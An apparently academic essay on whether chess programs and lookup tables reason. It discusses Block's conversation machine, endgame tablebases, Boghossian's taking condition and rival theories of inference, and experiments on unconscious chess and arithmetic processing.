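Block used an imaginary lookup machine to argue that behaviour is not enough for intelligence, by which he meant possessing thought or reason. He was arguing against a definition that counts anything as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever someone types. The definition was inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

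Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour with at least one of them responding sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it.

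He supports this with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant, but the grandmasters are playing each other. Once we know his method, Jones's moves are no longer evidence of his intelligence.

One objection to the conversation machine is that nobody could build it, but Van Emden and Vellino overestimate how many texts it would have to store. They assume texts of 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,024, or 2¹⁰, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰ possible texts. Because most of these are nonsense, they assume that English has a redundancy of 3/4 and divide the total by four, giving 2⁴⁹⁸, far more than the number of particles in the universe. They should have divided the exponent by four instead, because redundancy reduces the information in every word, here from 10 bits to 2.5. The result is 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷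 texts. This is far below the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe, but storing even one byte per text would still take more than 10²⁴ times as much space as the seven-piece tables.

The larger claim does hold for longer conversations. For 2,000 words, the corrected method gives 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵, which is close to the 10¹⁵⁰⁰ that Block considers for an hour's conversation. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how much information physical space could store and transmit, and reports in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorising machine could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

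Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as passing the test, but not to someone who only says that passing is good evidence of intelligence in the real world. The endgame table already exists, so an argument based on it doesn't have to rely on logical possibility.

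The table also avoids another objection. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's lack of intelligence comes from its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. But a lookup program and a full search program that break ties between equally good moves in the same way will make the same move in every position of the ending. Anyone who judges by moves alone must say that both reason or that neither does. It is more plausible that the search program at least comes closer to reasoning, since it compares what would happen after different moves. Presumably neither program is conscious, so if only one reasons, consciousness cannot explain the difference.

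A critic can still say that neither the database nor the search program reasons, and that search is just a better imitation. Block's argument cannot settle this, because he does not say exactly what kind of processing is enough. He suggests only that intelligence needs a certain "richness", which may involve applying general principles of problem solving and learning. He also does not think that more calculation would necessarily help. He imagines a computer that predicts a philosopher's replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in the philosopher's body, and argues that it would be calculating paths, not doing philosophy. The chess program's defender can answer that its intermediate steps are about the problem it is solving, since they represent moves and replies rather than the particles in a chess player's brain. This answer depends on whether the program's states really are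 about chess.

### Whether the reasoning happened earlier

If search is reasoning, then so was filling in the table, because the computer compared moves by their consequences. The lookup program's moves would then come from earlier reasoning, but the program uses the result without repeating the steps that led to it. Similarly, someone who worked out yesterday that she needs the early train, and today remembers only that conclusion, is not inferring it again.

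Block adds that his conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident. Likewise, a correct endgame table produced by accident would give the same moves through the same lookups, even though no one had reasoned about those moves. How a table was made explains why we should trust its entries, but it doesn't make looking them up a form of reasoning.

Changing the goal also shows the difference. Suppose the players agree that whoever gets checkmated wins. The full search program would play the new game correctly after a change to one rule, but the lookup program would need a newly computed table. This is because the search program uses the goal in choosing each move, whereas the lookup program takes its moves from a table that was computed using the goal before the game began.

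McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, defends the table in a different way. He agrees that a table written by people acting out every conversation would only pass on their thoughts. He starts instead with a computer model of a person that has whatever mental states such a model can have, leaving phenomenal consciousness aside. Software could then rewrite the model, replacing its repeated steps with separate instructions for each case, until it became a lookup table. Each rewriting would preserve the model's behaviour, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which its intelligence would disappear, so he concludes that we cannot rule out that the table is intelligent.

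A chess program that searches can save each result and look it up when the same position recurs. After enough games it would rarely need to search, and for a small ending it would eventually have a complete table of results. Each saved result would replace a comparison that the program would otherwise have made, so it could reason less and less without there being a moment when it stopped. The lack of a sharp boundary would not make reasoning and lookup the same, just as red is not yellow although one can shade into the other.

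Modern tables complicate this contrast because they do not list moves. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* describes one set of files that records whether each position is won, drawn or lost, and another that records the distance to the next capture or pawn move. To choose a move, a program must list the legal moves and look up the position after each one. The program therefore represents the positions that could follow and compares them according to a goal, and doing this was supposed to distinguish a chess program from a thermostat.

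If a capture loses to a recapture, this program rejects it because the resulting position is labelled "lost". The recapture itself plays no part in the choice. One could call this a very simple case of reasoning, like the heating controller's comparison of two starting times. Or one could say that reasoning requires the program to represent at least some of what makes the move bad. The second view fits the argument from goals, representations and evaluation better, because that argument relied on particular facts counting for or against a move. But it implies that comparing options is not enough for practical reasoning.

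Many chess programs combine search with lookup. *Syzygy tablebases*, a documentation page for the chess program Stockfish, explains that when a position has too many pieces for the tables, the program searches and consults the tables during the search. It might find that one exchange leads to a seven-piece ending that the table lists as won, while another leads to a draw. The stored results work like premises that a person remembers. A mathematician who uses a theorem without proving it again is still reasoning, so if search is reasoning, search that uses stored results is too.

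When the current position is in the tables, Stockfish first uses them to find the moves that preserve the win or draw. If only one move does, Stockfish plays it immediately. If several do, it searches to choose among them. It may then reason about which winning move to play, but not about whether those moves win. So a mixed program can reason about some of its moves and only look up others, much as a chess master plays a memorised opening and begins to calculate when the opponent does something new.

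## A person who infers that the streets are wet

A woman wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so she concludes that they are wet and puts on boots instead of sandals. This is an uncontroversial case of reasoning, although it took her no effort and she never asked herself whether her conclusion followed. If we knew what makes this an inference, we could check whether a chess program does the same kind of thing when it declines a capture.

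The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, uses this example to ask how inferring differs from one thought merely following another.

### Why causing a thought is not enough

The woman's memory of the rain must have helped cause her conclusion. If she believed that the streets were wet only because she heard cars splashing past, she did not infer it from the rain. But one belief can cause another without any inference. In an example Boghossian borrows from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees a friend called Aline. His belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped cause the last, but he did not infer the stain from Aline's presence.

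Even when one thought causes another directly, without a spilled cup in between, the thinker may not have inferred the second from the first. Boghossian's next example is a habitual depressive. Whenever this man thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, because of what the first is about, but he doesn't seem to infer one from the other.

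The difference can't be only that the man's fun is no evidence of suffering, because people also infer things from bad evidence. Someone who concludes from a horoscope that they will pass an exam has still reasoned, though badly. Boghossian therefore proposes the taking condition, which he develops from a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. The woman takes the rain to support her view about the streets, whereas the depressive doesn't take his fun to support anything.

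The example of the depressive may show less than this. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, points out that the man probably believed all along that the world is full of suffering, and that the thought about fun only brought this belief to mind. That would explain, without mentioning taking, why he makes no inference. If he instead forms a new belief, it is unclear why this wouldn't be a bizarrely irrational inference.

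Smithies also imagines that the man does take his fun to support a conclusion about suffering, and that this somehow causes him to believe he is the King of Spain. He still hasn't inferred that he is a king. The taking has to cause the conclusion in the right way, as Boghossian admits, and philosophers disagree about what that way is. So the taking condition can't fully explain the difference between inference and association, though it might be part of the explanation.

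### From explicit reasoning down to machines

*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) collects the many things that people call inference and numbers the human cases. In fully explicit reasoning, numbered 2.0, the thinker considers her premises, asks what else they give her reason to believe, takes a conclusion to follow, knows the principle that makes it follow, and believes the conclusion for that reason. Someone working out a proof may do all of this. At 1.75, she sees that the conclusion follows but doesn't know the principle. The inference about the wet streets is 1.5, because the thinker reaches the conclusion at once, without explicitly asking what follows or explicitly thinking about whether her premises support it.

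Jack, a child playing hide-and-seek, is at 1.25. He sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree and concludes that she must be behind a different one, since she would not have left her bicycle where she was hiding. Unlike the woman, Jack may not be able to think that one thing supports another. The scale continues below him, without numbers, to animals, the human visual system, and finally computers and other machines.

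To decide which of these belong together, Boghossian asks what epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, needs the word "inference" for. He gives three marks:

- Basing: in inferring, the thinker establishes the premises as her reason for believing the conclusion.
- Quality: others can assess the belief as resting on good or bad reasons.
- Responsibility: others can hold her responsible for having reasoned well or badly.

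Assessing a process as good or bad is different from holding someone responsible for it. A doctor, for example, can assess someone's digestion without holding him directly responsible for it. Boghossian says a thinker is responsible for an inference only if inferring is something she does and could have done differently if she had thought that desirable.

He keeps all the human cases, including Jack, and excludes the rest. He excludes machines because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, although we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. He excludes the visual system because we don't blame a person for its workings, and animals because they seem to lack the necessary control.

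On this view, the machines are excluded for some reason other than a lack of experience. Consciousness is not one of the three marks of inference, and it is not enough for inference. Animals are presumably conscious, and the visual system belongs to a conscious person, yet neither counts as inferring. The depressive is conscious of both his thoughts and still doesn't infer one from the other.

Boghossian also concedes that content-sensitive transitions, in which one state leads to another because of what the states represent, may well account for what we are tempted to call inference in animals, visual systems and machines. He can therefore accept that a chess program moves from representing a recapture to assigning a low score, and deny only that this is the kind of inference he is studying.

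### Lewis Carroll's regress

The taking condition has a problem that goes back to a short piece by Lewis Carroll from 1895. Suppose that taking is a belief. The woman would then believe that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet. If this belief is another premise, she has three premises instead of two, and the taking condition applies again. She must now believe that these three support the conclusion, which adds a fourth, and so on. She would need infinitely many premises to infer that the streets are wet.

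The woman must therefore take her premises to support her conclusion without this taking being a premise itself, but this leads to two further regresses. The first arises if she infers that her premises support the conclusion, because that earlier inference needs a taking of its own. The second arises if she accepts a general principle about arguments of a certain form, because she seems to need another inference to apply it to the rain.

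Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, turns these into a dilemma. If the taking is general, the thinker needs a further inference to apply it to the case at hand. If it is specific to the case, she would seemingly have to derive it from something general, since people can make endlessly many new inferences of the same kind. Either way, each inference requires another. Moving the process into an unconscious part of the mind doesn't help, because that part cannot complete an infinite task either.

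In 2012 Boghossian rejected several solutions, including the idea that taking is an intuition, a state in which something simply seems true to the thinker. By 2018 he had accepted it. We don't infer our intuitions, so the first regress never starts. A person takes the premises to support the conclusion because she has a vivid impression that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be true too.

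For the second regress, Boghossian gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. He says this general intention guides each stroke without the player having to infer what to do. Smithies objects that the player hits a backhand only because he also believes the ball is coming to his left, and that combining this belief with his intention looks just like an inference, even if he has no time to make it consciously.

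But the woman has no vivid impression of support. Boghossian says that her taking is tacit, and compares it to following the rules for operating a phone. People first follow these rules explicitly, and later the rules guide them while they think about other things. If the phone doesn't respond, they try to recall the rule. The comparison makes tacit guidance plausible, but a tacit taking weakens the answer to the first regress. According to Smithies, an intuition can justify an inference without needing justification itself because it is a conscious appearance. A tacit state is not an appearance, so it's unclear why it wouldn't need justification. The answer therefore works better for someone checking a proof than for the woman with the boots.

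An appeal to intuition may not make experience necessary. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that many conscious states have no distinctive feel, and that takings can be among them. His example is the many judgments a person makes wordlessly when looking around a room. He hesitates to put this in terms of Block's distinction, but says the two are closely related. If a taking need not feel like anything, the taking condition alone doesn't show that a reasoner must have experiences.

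A chess program easily avoids the regress. It compares the moves' guaranteed scores and plays the move with the higher one. It doesn't infer that choice from a stored premise that a higher score supports a move. Boghossian would reply that a step like this is too easy, since a designer can wire in any transition. A creature could go straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians centuries to prove, without appreciating why the theorem follows.

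This shows that a built-in step need not be sensible, but Wright's argument suggests that people must also make some built-in steps. If the thinker's taking is to guide her without a further inference, she must make at least one rational transition that no taking guides. Wright sees no good reason why ordinary inferences could not be of this kind, and concludes that we should drop the taking condition.

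### Inference without taking

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, argue that the condition isn't needed to explain what its defenders use it to explain. For instance, Boghossian says that an ordinary person cannot infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms because she cannot take the axioms to support it. McHugh and Way reply that she may be unable to take them that way because there are limits on how irrational people can be, but such limits could directly explain why she cannot make the inference.

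They reply similarly to the point that it would be very odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain doesn't support that." Someone who said this would be going wrong by her own standards, which can explain the oddness without supposing that every inference involves a belief about support.

McHugh and Way hold that a person who infers treats her premises as if they supported her conclusion. This requires less than taking them to support it. A driver who slows down and brakes gently treats the road as icy, and may do so from habit without thinking that it is icy. But McHugh and Way still hold that the whole thinker, rather than a part of her, makes the inference, and that she does so actively.

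The philosopher Hilary Kornblith requires less for reasoning. In *On Reflection* (2012), which Boghossian quotes, he compares a frog with a piping plover, a small bird that nests on the ground. If someone rolls metal pellets past the frog, it takes each one for a fly and eats it. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith says that the bird combines what it perceives with stored information, and that this is reasoning because its representational states interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian objects that the depressive's thoughts also interact on the basis of their content. His objection depends on the example of the depressive, which Smithies has given reasons to doubt.

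In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel discusses people who don't know what they are responding to. A customer at a post office is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. She is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions and way of handling packages, but she could not say so. Siegel counts this as an inference because the customer's judgment can be better or worse founded depending on what led to it. The customer could not become aware by reflection that she takes those particular features to support her judgment. One could say that she takes them to support it without ever being able to discover this, but Siegel doubts that this would explain anything more.

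For Siegel, then, an inference is a distinctive kind of response to information. She contrasts this response with association and bypass rather than defining it in simpler terms. In association, a person responds to a concept and not to a claim, as when any thought about salt leads to some thought about pepper. In what she calls bypass, a person has relevant information but doesn't respond to it. For example, someone who knows that a café is closed on Mondays may still plan to have lunch there on Monday.

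Wright proposes, more simply, that a thinker infers a conclusion when her reason for accepting it is that she accepts the premises. He treats inference as a special case of acting for a reason. Someone might walk to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. She need not also think that her desire and belief are good reasons for walking there. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Wright admits that he has no further account of what it is to act for one reason rather than another.

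### Rules built into the architecture

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) offer a definition of inference that a machine could in principle meet. They want to describe inference as psychologists find it, whether or not it justifies anyone's beliefs. Suppose your landlord is usually the one who opens your front door, but you know he is abroad. You are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously notice the door opening, yet a moment later you believe that your roommate is home. You seem to have used your knowledge about the landlord without being aware of the sound or the reasoning. They also cite experiments in which people appear to make simple deductions without awareness.

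They call the basic kind of step a bare inferential transition. It has three conditions. The states at both ends must be sentence-like, with parts that have definite roles, unlike a photograph. A rule built into the system must lead from one state to the other because of how these parts fit together. And nothing else may intervene to cause the step. For example, the thought that Bertha is a brown cow may lead to the thought that Bertha is a cow through a rule that drops the adjective.

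A rule that leads from one kind of state to another is built into a system if the system produces a state of the second kind whenever a state of the first kind occurs, as long as nothing interferes. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress cannot start. The step doesn't have to be conscious either. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a richer kind of inference in which the thinker is also disposed to endorse the step with a "therefore" thought, but they don't require consciousness for that.

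They distinguish such steps from associations by what can change them. If you learn that bananas are really red and that someone has been tricking you, you stop inferring that a thing is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. An association doesn't respond to evidence in this way, and breaking it requires repeatedly presenting one item without the other.

A logical rule applies whatever the subject. For example, one such rule leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". An engineer could build a system that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", but its built-in rule would be about rain and streets, so it would not be a logical rule.

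### Verdicts on the program that declined the capture

In the earlier example, the program did not take a knight because a black pawn could then take its queen. Most of these philosophers are concerned with inferences that end in beliefs, whereas the program's process ends in a choice. But the process also includes a step closer to theoretical inference, from the recapture to the line's score of −6, and we can ask whether either the step or the choice involves reasoning.

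| Account | What inference needs | Does the program infer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | Taking, with basing, quality and responsibility | No | We do not hold it responsible |
| Kornblith | Representations that interact on the basis of content | Yes, if its numbers represent | The recapture lowers the score because a queen is lost |
| McHugh and Way | A thinker who actively treats premises as support | Unclear | It treats the recapture as a cost, but may not be an agent |
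| Siegel | A response to information that reflects on the thinker's rationality | Unclear | It responds to the recapture, but may have no rationality to assess |
| Wright | Accepting a conclusion for the reason that one accepts the premises | Unclear | He does not explain what having a reason consists in |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Built-in logical rules for sentence-like states | No | Its rules are about chess pieces and numbers |

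Kornblith's verdict is less secure than it looks. The frog seemed not to reason partly because it never learned from its mistakes, and Shannon's basic program doesn't learn either. Without a random element, it would lose the same game again if its opponent repeated the same moves. But it does combine the current position with stored information about how pieces move and what they are worth, as the plover combines what it sees with what it remembers. Whether the program reasons therefore depends on whether reasoning requires learning as well as combining information.

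Siegel's notion of bypass captures the difference between two versions of the program. One version stops searching right after White's move, so it takes the knight. The black pawn is in its memory the whole time, but it doesn't use that information in choosing its move, like the person who plans Monday lunch at the closed café. The other version searches one move further, uses the information, and doesn't take the knight. So even a machine can have a fact without responding to it. But Siegel sets aside processes that have no bearing on a subject's rational standing, such as those of early vision. Someone who thinks that a program has no such standing would put its search in that category.

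The last verdict in the table needs explaining, because the program meets some of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirements. Its record of a move has parts with fixed roles, and its choice isn't an association, since it takes the knight as soon as the black pawn is gone, with no retraining. But the rule that generates the recapture is about how pawns capture, and the rule that scores it is about the worth of a queen. The rule for comparing scores would work in other games, but it depends on the size of a number rather than the structure of a sentence.

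By this standard, the simple device that prints "Q" when it receives "P or Q" and "not-P" comes closer to inferring than the chess program does, provided that its strings count as representations. A second chess program could store sentences such as "if the queen takes the knight, the pawn can take the queen" and derive the loss by general logical rules. It might then decline the capture because of the same facts as the first program. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reasonably say that only the second program makes logical inferences. But that difference seems too small to decide whether a player had a reason to leave the knight alone. They also say that conscious human reasoning includes much besides these inferences, such as combining goals with beliefs.

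The table doesn't list experience among the reasons. Smithies comes closest to making it decisive. He thinks that much reasoning is unconscious, and describes someone who goes to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the forecast and wakes up knowing the answer. But he suggests that a representation may belong to the person, and not just to one of her parts, only if she could consciously access it. If so, the program has no representations of its own, and so makes no inferences of its own. Like Searle's Connection Principle, this would exclude the program because its states can't be consciously accessed, whatever rules connect them.

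### Responsibility, consciousness and control

If machines don't count as reasoners because we don't hold them responsible, we can still ask why we don't. One possible reason is that they aren't conscious, but Boghossian himself says that a transition can be conscious and sensitive to content without the thinker being responsible for it. He also requires control, and it is easier to say what kind of control the program lacks than to show that experience would supply it.

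The program could not have considered whether 9 was the right value for a queen and changed it. CAPS-II came a little closer because it looked for a remedy when a line went wrong, but it couldn't question the rules it used to find one. For a related reason, Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, denies that simple robots reason. They cannot ask whether one proposition follows from another, or whether two are consistent, and let the answer guide what they believe. This is a limit on what the robots can represent. A machine that could examine its own steps in this way would have more control, but Pettit's description doesn't imply that it would have to feel anything.

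Mark Richard, a critic whom Boghossian answers at length, thinks that even people often lack direct control over their inferences. A man finds that a light won't turn on and concludes that he probably pulled out a wire while changing the bulb. A quick process he can't observe produces this conclusion. Richard says the man is still responsible for it because he can check it and then keep or reject it, much as a manager is responsible for products she didn't assemble. If Richard is right, the inference itself could be as automatic as anything in a chess program, and the man would differ from the program in what he can do afterwards.

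Boghossian replies that this makes the man responsible for the belief but not for the reasoning, because he would be just as responsible for checking a belief that had popped into his head. And to check it he would have to reason explicitly, so not all reasoning can be automatic. This is a good reply if the question is how people can be responsible for their reasoning. But it shows that the automatic process was not an inference only if we already accept that people are responsible for every inference they make.

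Smithies rejects that assumption. Toddlers and dogs act for good or bad reasons, even though adults do not blame them for what they do. He thinks that responsibility requires the ability to reflect on one's reasons, but that acting or believing for a reason does not. Nobody can blame the program for taking a poisoned knight. That is therefore a good reason to think it cannot reflect, but only a weak reason to think that the recapture played no part in its reasoning.

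### Whether epistemology decides what reasoning is

Boghossian says that it is up to us to say what we are interested in, and he stipulates an interest in the notion of inference that matters to epistemology. He doesn't mind if psychologists use the word "inference" for what the visual system does, as long as they don't forget the difference in responsibility. So anyone who cites him to show that chess programs do not reason has to add that he chose which notion of reasoning to study.

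Choosing a notion of reasoning to suit a purpose doesn't make the results arbitrary. Boghossian's marks capture a real difference between a person who can answer for her conclusion and a program that cannot. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum instead want to explain how minds get from one thought to another, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who can be blamed. A conclusion about the chess program drawn for one of these purposes need not conflict with a conclusion drawn for the other.

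Epistemology may need more than one notion of inference. Smithies describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know that her father is home, and it is hard to see how she could know this without inferring it from the sound. Yet she has no concept of support, and nobody holds her responsible for her reasoning. Boghossian is reluctant to rely on claims about the minds of creatures we don't understand well, and he could say that the toddler makes only a content-sensitive transition, of the kind he allows in machines. But if such a transition can give a toddler knowledge, epistemologists have to study it too, and they would need a further reason not to call it inference.

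## Human inference without awareness

Stories of people who wake up knowing the answer to a question, like the one Smithies gives, are hard to check, because nobody knows how much of the work they did before falling asleep or just after waking. Psychologists have therefore tried showing people things they cannot consciously see and measuring whether these still affect what they do. A clear positive result would support the claim that reasoning without consciousness is possible, but would not by itself support the claim that a chess program reasons.

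### Judging check on a hidden board

*Playing Chess Unconsciously* (Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues, 2009) compared 12 chess players with 24 novices who had played at most 100 games. Each participant saw a three-by-three board with a king in the upper left corner and a rook or knight on another square. They pressed one key if the king was in check and another if it was not. Just before this board appeared, the researchers flashed a different one for 20 milliseconds, with patterns of random dots before and after it to keep people from seeing it.

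On half of the trials, the hidden board had the same correct answer as the visible one. The players responded 11 milliseconds faster on these trials, while the novices showed no difference. The effect size for the players (partial eta squared) was .62, meaning that the match between the boards explained 62% of the variation in response times that other factors in the analysis did not. The figure is high because the players' gains were consistent, although the average gain was only about 2% of their average response time of 529 milliseconds.

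Afterwards, the participants tried to say whether each hidden board showed a check. The researchers scored them with d′, which measures how well people tell two things apart and is 0 for guessing. The players scored 0.05 and the novices −0.02, and neither score differed reliably from 0.

This looks like a small inference, because neither the piece nor its square is enough on its own to show whether there is a check. A rook gives check from the upper right corner but not from the lower middle square, and the reverse is true of a knight. The players also responded faster after hidden boards they never consciously saw during the experiment, so they had not just learned to connect certain pictures with certain keys.

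Kiesel and colleagues considered the simpler explanation that players remember typical checking patterns and recognise them. To test it, they removed the king and gave 12 other players a new task. The players pressed one key for a rook on a white square or a knight on a black one, and another key for the reverse. They still had to combine a piece with a place, but the combination no longer meant anything in chess. This time the hidden boards had no reliable effect. Kiesel and colleagues concluded that chess players recognise checks from patterns stored through practice, instead of combining piece and place.

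If so, the players recognised a check without awareness but did not work out what would follow from a move, which is closer to looking up an endgame position than to searching. The second experiment isn't decisive, though. As Kiesel and colleagues acknowledge, it changed both the boards and the task, so the effect may have disappeared because the task was unfamiliar. A small effect could also easily go undetected in a group of 12 players.

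Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2022), in *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, used larger boards and added a harder task, telling checkmate from mere check. Their 17 experts responded about 55 milliseconds faster after a matching board when looking for check, but showed no such gain when looking for mate. Küchelmann and colleagues suggest that detecting mate takes conscious comparison and an exhaustive search. But their first boards stayed on screen for 100 milliseconds and were followed by a blank screen instead of a mask, so people may well have seen them. If they did, the missing effect for mate is not evidence either way about whether detecting mate needs consciousness.

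The results of Küchelmann and colleagues also fit poorly with the earlier ones from Kiesel and colleagues, who say in a footnote that most of their "experts" were intermediate players, with an average rating of 1,746. Küchelmann and colleagues counted anyone between 1,200 and 1,850 as intermediate, and their 15 intermediates showed no effect even for check. The two studies used different boards, but we should be cautious about a finding from 12 people that a later study reproduced only in stronger players.

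### Hidden sums

Arithmetic is a better test of reasoning, because few people have memorised the answer to 9 − 3 − 4. Someone who solves it has to subtract 3, remember the 6, and then subtract 4. Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, reported that people can do this without consciously seeing the problem.

Researchers have used continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees the problem while the other sees rapidly changing coloured shapes. This can keep the problem out of awareness for seconds. Ordinary masking is reliable, but Hesselmann and Moors point out in *Definitely maybe* that it works only for very brief displays.

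In one experiment, the hidden problem lasted 1.7 or 2 seconds, and participants then read aloud a visible number. After a hidden subtraction, they were faster if the number was the answer, by about 15 milliseconds on one estimate (F(1,15) = 16.79, p = .001). A second experiment with shorter displays gave a similar but statistically weaker result (p = .027). Neither experiment showed any effect for addition, which is odd, since people find addition easier. In a third experiment, participants judged visible sums such as 9 + 6 = 15 after a hidden sum such as 8 + 7. They made errors on 3.2% of trials when the two sums had the same answer and on 4.4% when the answers differed.

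Sklar and colleagues left out everyone who reported seeing any part of the hidden problems or who beat chance on a test of whether they could see them. Shanks, in *Regressive research*, argues that selecting people after the fact creates a bias, because scores on such a test depend partly on luck. Some people who could see a little will guess badly, score at chance, and stay in the analysis as "unaware". A group selected for low scores will therefore tend to be more aware than its scores suggest.

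Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original data. Moors told Retraction Watch, in *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017), that the evidence was much weaker than they had thought. They first reproduced the published figures exactly. But the original analysis had not accounted for some visible numbers being quicker to say than others. Once they allowed for this, the subtraction data only slightly favoured an effect, and the combined addition and subtraction data slightly favoured no effect. They also looked for a known sign of number processing, which is that someone with the number 2 in mind usually responds faster to 3 than to 8, but did not find it.

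Finally, they tried to tell from the response time on each trial whether the visible number was the answer to the hidden subtraction. Their two methods were right 51% and 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weaker evidence against unconscious subtraction than it seems, because the normal variation between single responses can easily obscure a real average difference of 15 milliseconds.

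Attempts to repeat the work have not settled the matter. Andrew Karpinski and colleagues tested 94 people with the original materials and at first reported unconscious addition but no unconscious subtraction, the reverse of the original finding. They then discovered a coding error, and Retraction Watch quotes the retraction notice as saying that the corrected data contained no evidence of unconscious arithmetic. A revised paper, Karpinski, Briggs and Yale's *A direct replication* (2019), reported unconscious subtraction but described the effect as weak. FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a successful replication.

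Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No evidence for unconscious initiation and following of arithmetic rules*, tested a related claim from 2012 that people can follow hidden instructions to do arithmetic. They found no such effect in two experiments with large samples. They also point out that larger studies have failed to replicate an influential finding that people unconsciously register whether an object fits its surroundings.

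So the evidence for unconscious arithmetic in several steps is too weak to support the possibility claim. But the failures don't show that calculation needs consciousness. Hiding a problem also weakens the brain's response to it, so the numbers may never have reached whatever system would have done the calculation. These experiments also hide the premises, whereas the woman who infers that the streets are wet is aware that it rained and unaware only of the step to her conclusion. People might often take unconscious steps from things they are aware of, even if they can do very little with things they never consciously see.

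These experiments measure awareness by testing whether people can report or distinguish what was on the hidden display, which is closer to measuring access consciousness than experience. If people can have brief experiences that they can't report, as Block's distinction allows, those who score at chance may still have experienced something. A positive result would therefore be better evidence of reasoning without access than of reasoning without experience.

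### Perception as unconscious inference

Long before these experiments, in the 1860s, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that we perceive objects by unconsciously working back from effects on our senses to their causes. He called the results "unconscious conclusions" but distinguished them from conclusions in the ordinary sense.

Judging size is a standard example of inference without awareness. According to Emmert's law, how large something looks is proportional to its apparent distance multiplied by the angle it takes up in the eye. If two trees take up the same angle and one seems twice as far away, that one should look twice as tall. The same rule can explain an illusion in which two equal bars lie across a drawing of railway tracks that run into the distance. The upper bar looks longer because it seems farther away. On Helmholtz's view, the visual system has reasonably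 inferred the bar's size from a misleading distance cue.

Bayesian models turn this into a calculation with probabilities. Suppose the eye receives an oval image, which could come from a round plate at an angle or from an oval plate seen face on. Say that 95% of plates are round, that a round plate gives an image like this 20% of the time, and that an oval plate does so 60% of the time. Then the probability that the plate is round is

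P(round | image) = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

The image alone favours an oval plate, but round plates are so common that "round" is still the better guess. In a recent version of the theory, from the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its guesses to reduce its prediction errors.

Nobody is conscious of these calculations, so whether they are really inference matters for the chess program. In *Literal Perceptual Inference*, Kiefer argues that they are. He adopts the philosopher Gilbert Harman's account, on which inferring means revising one's view to make it more coherent while changing as little as possible. Seeing the plate as round can be such a revision, since it makes the best overall sense of the image and what one already knows about plates. Kiefer says that the taking condition demands too much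 if it requires more than a disposition to draw the conclusion from the premises. He also thinks it begs the question to assume that conscious reasoning differs, as reasoning, from the unconscious kind.

One objection is that people also reason badly, which a process that makes beliefs coherent seems unable to explain. Kiefer suggests that apparently bad reasoning is often good reasoning about the wrong problem. Someone who forgets how common round plates are, and treats both kinds as equally likely, will calculate correctly from the wrong figures and put the probability of a round plate at 25% instead of 86%. This explanation works well for neglected probabilities but is less convincing as a general rule, because one can describe almost any mistake as the right answer to some other question.

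Ludwig and Munroe, in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, deny that the visual system infers anything. They say that inferring is something a thinker does in moving from some attitudes, such as beliefs, to others. If the visual system makes inferences that the person does not make, it must be a second thinker inside her. But they argue that it makes sense to attribute beliefs only to something that also has preferences and acts on both, and the visual system has a function, as the heart does, but no preferences.

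The visual system also seems to lack the necessary concepts. To infer a tree's height from Emmert's law, a thinker would need concepts of angle, distance and multiplication, and would have to be able to use them in other tasks. A vision scientist can multiply prices as well as distances, but nobody supposes that her visual system can multiply prices. Ludwig and Munroe add that the premises and the conclusion would belong to different subjects, since the calculation happens in the visual system and the experience of a tall tree belongs to the person.

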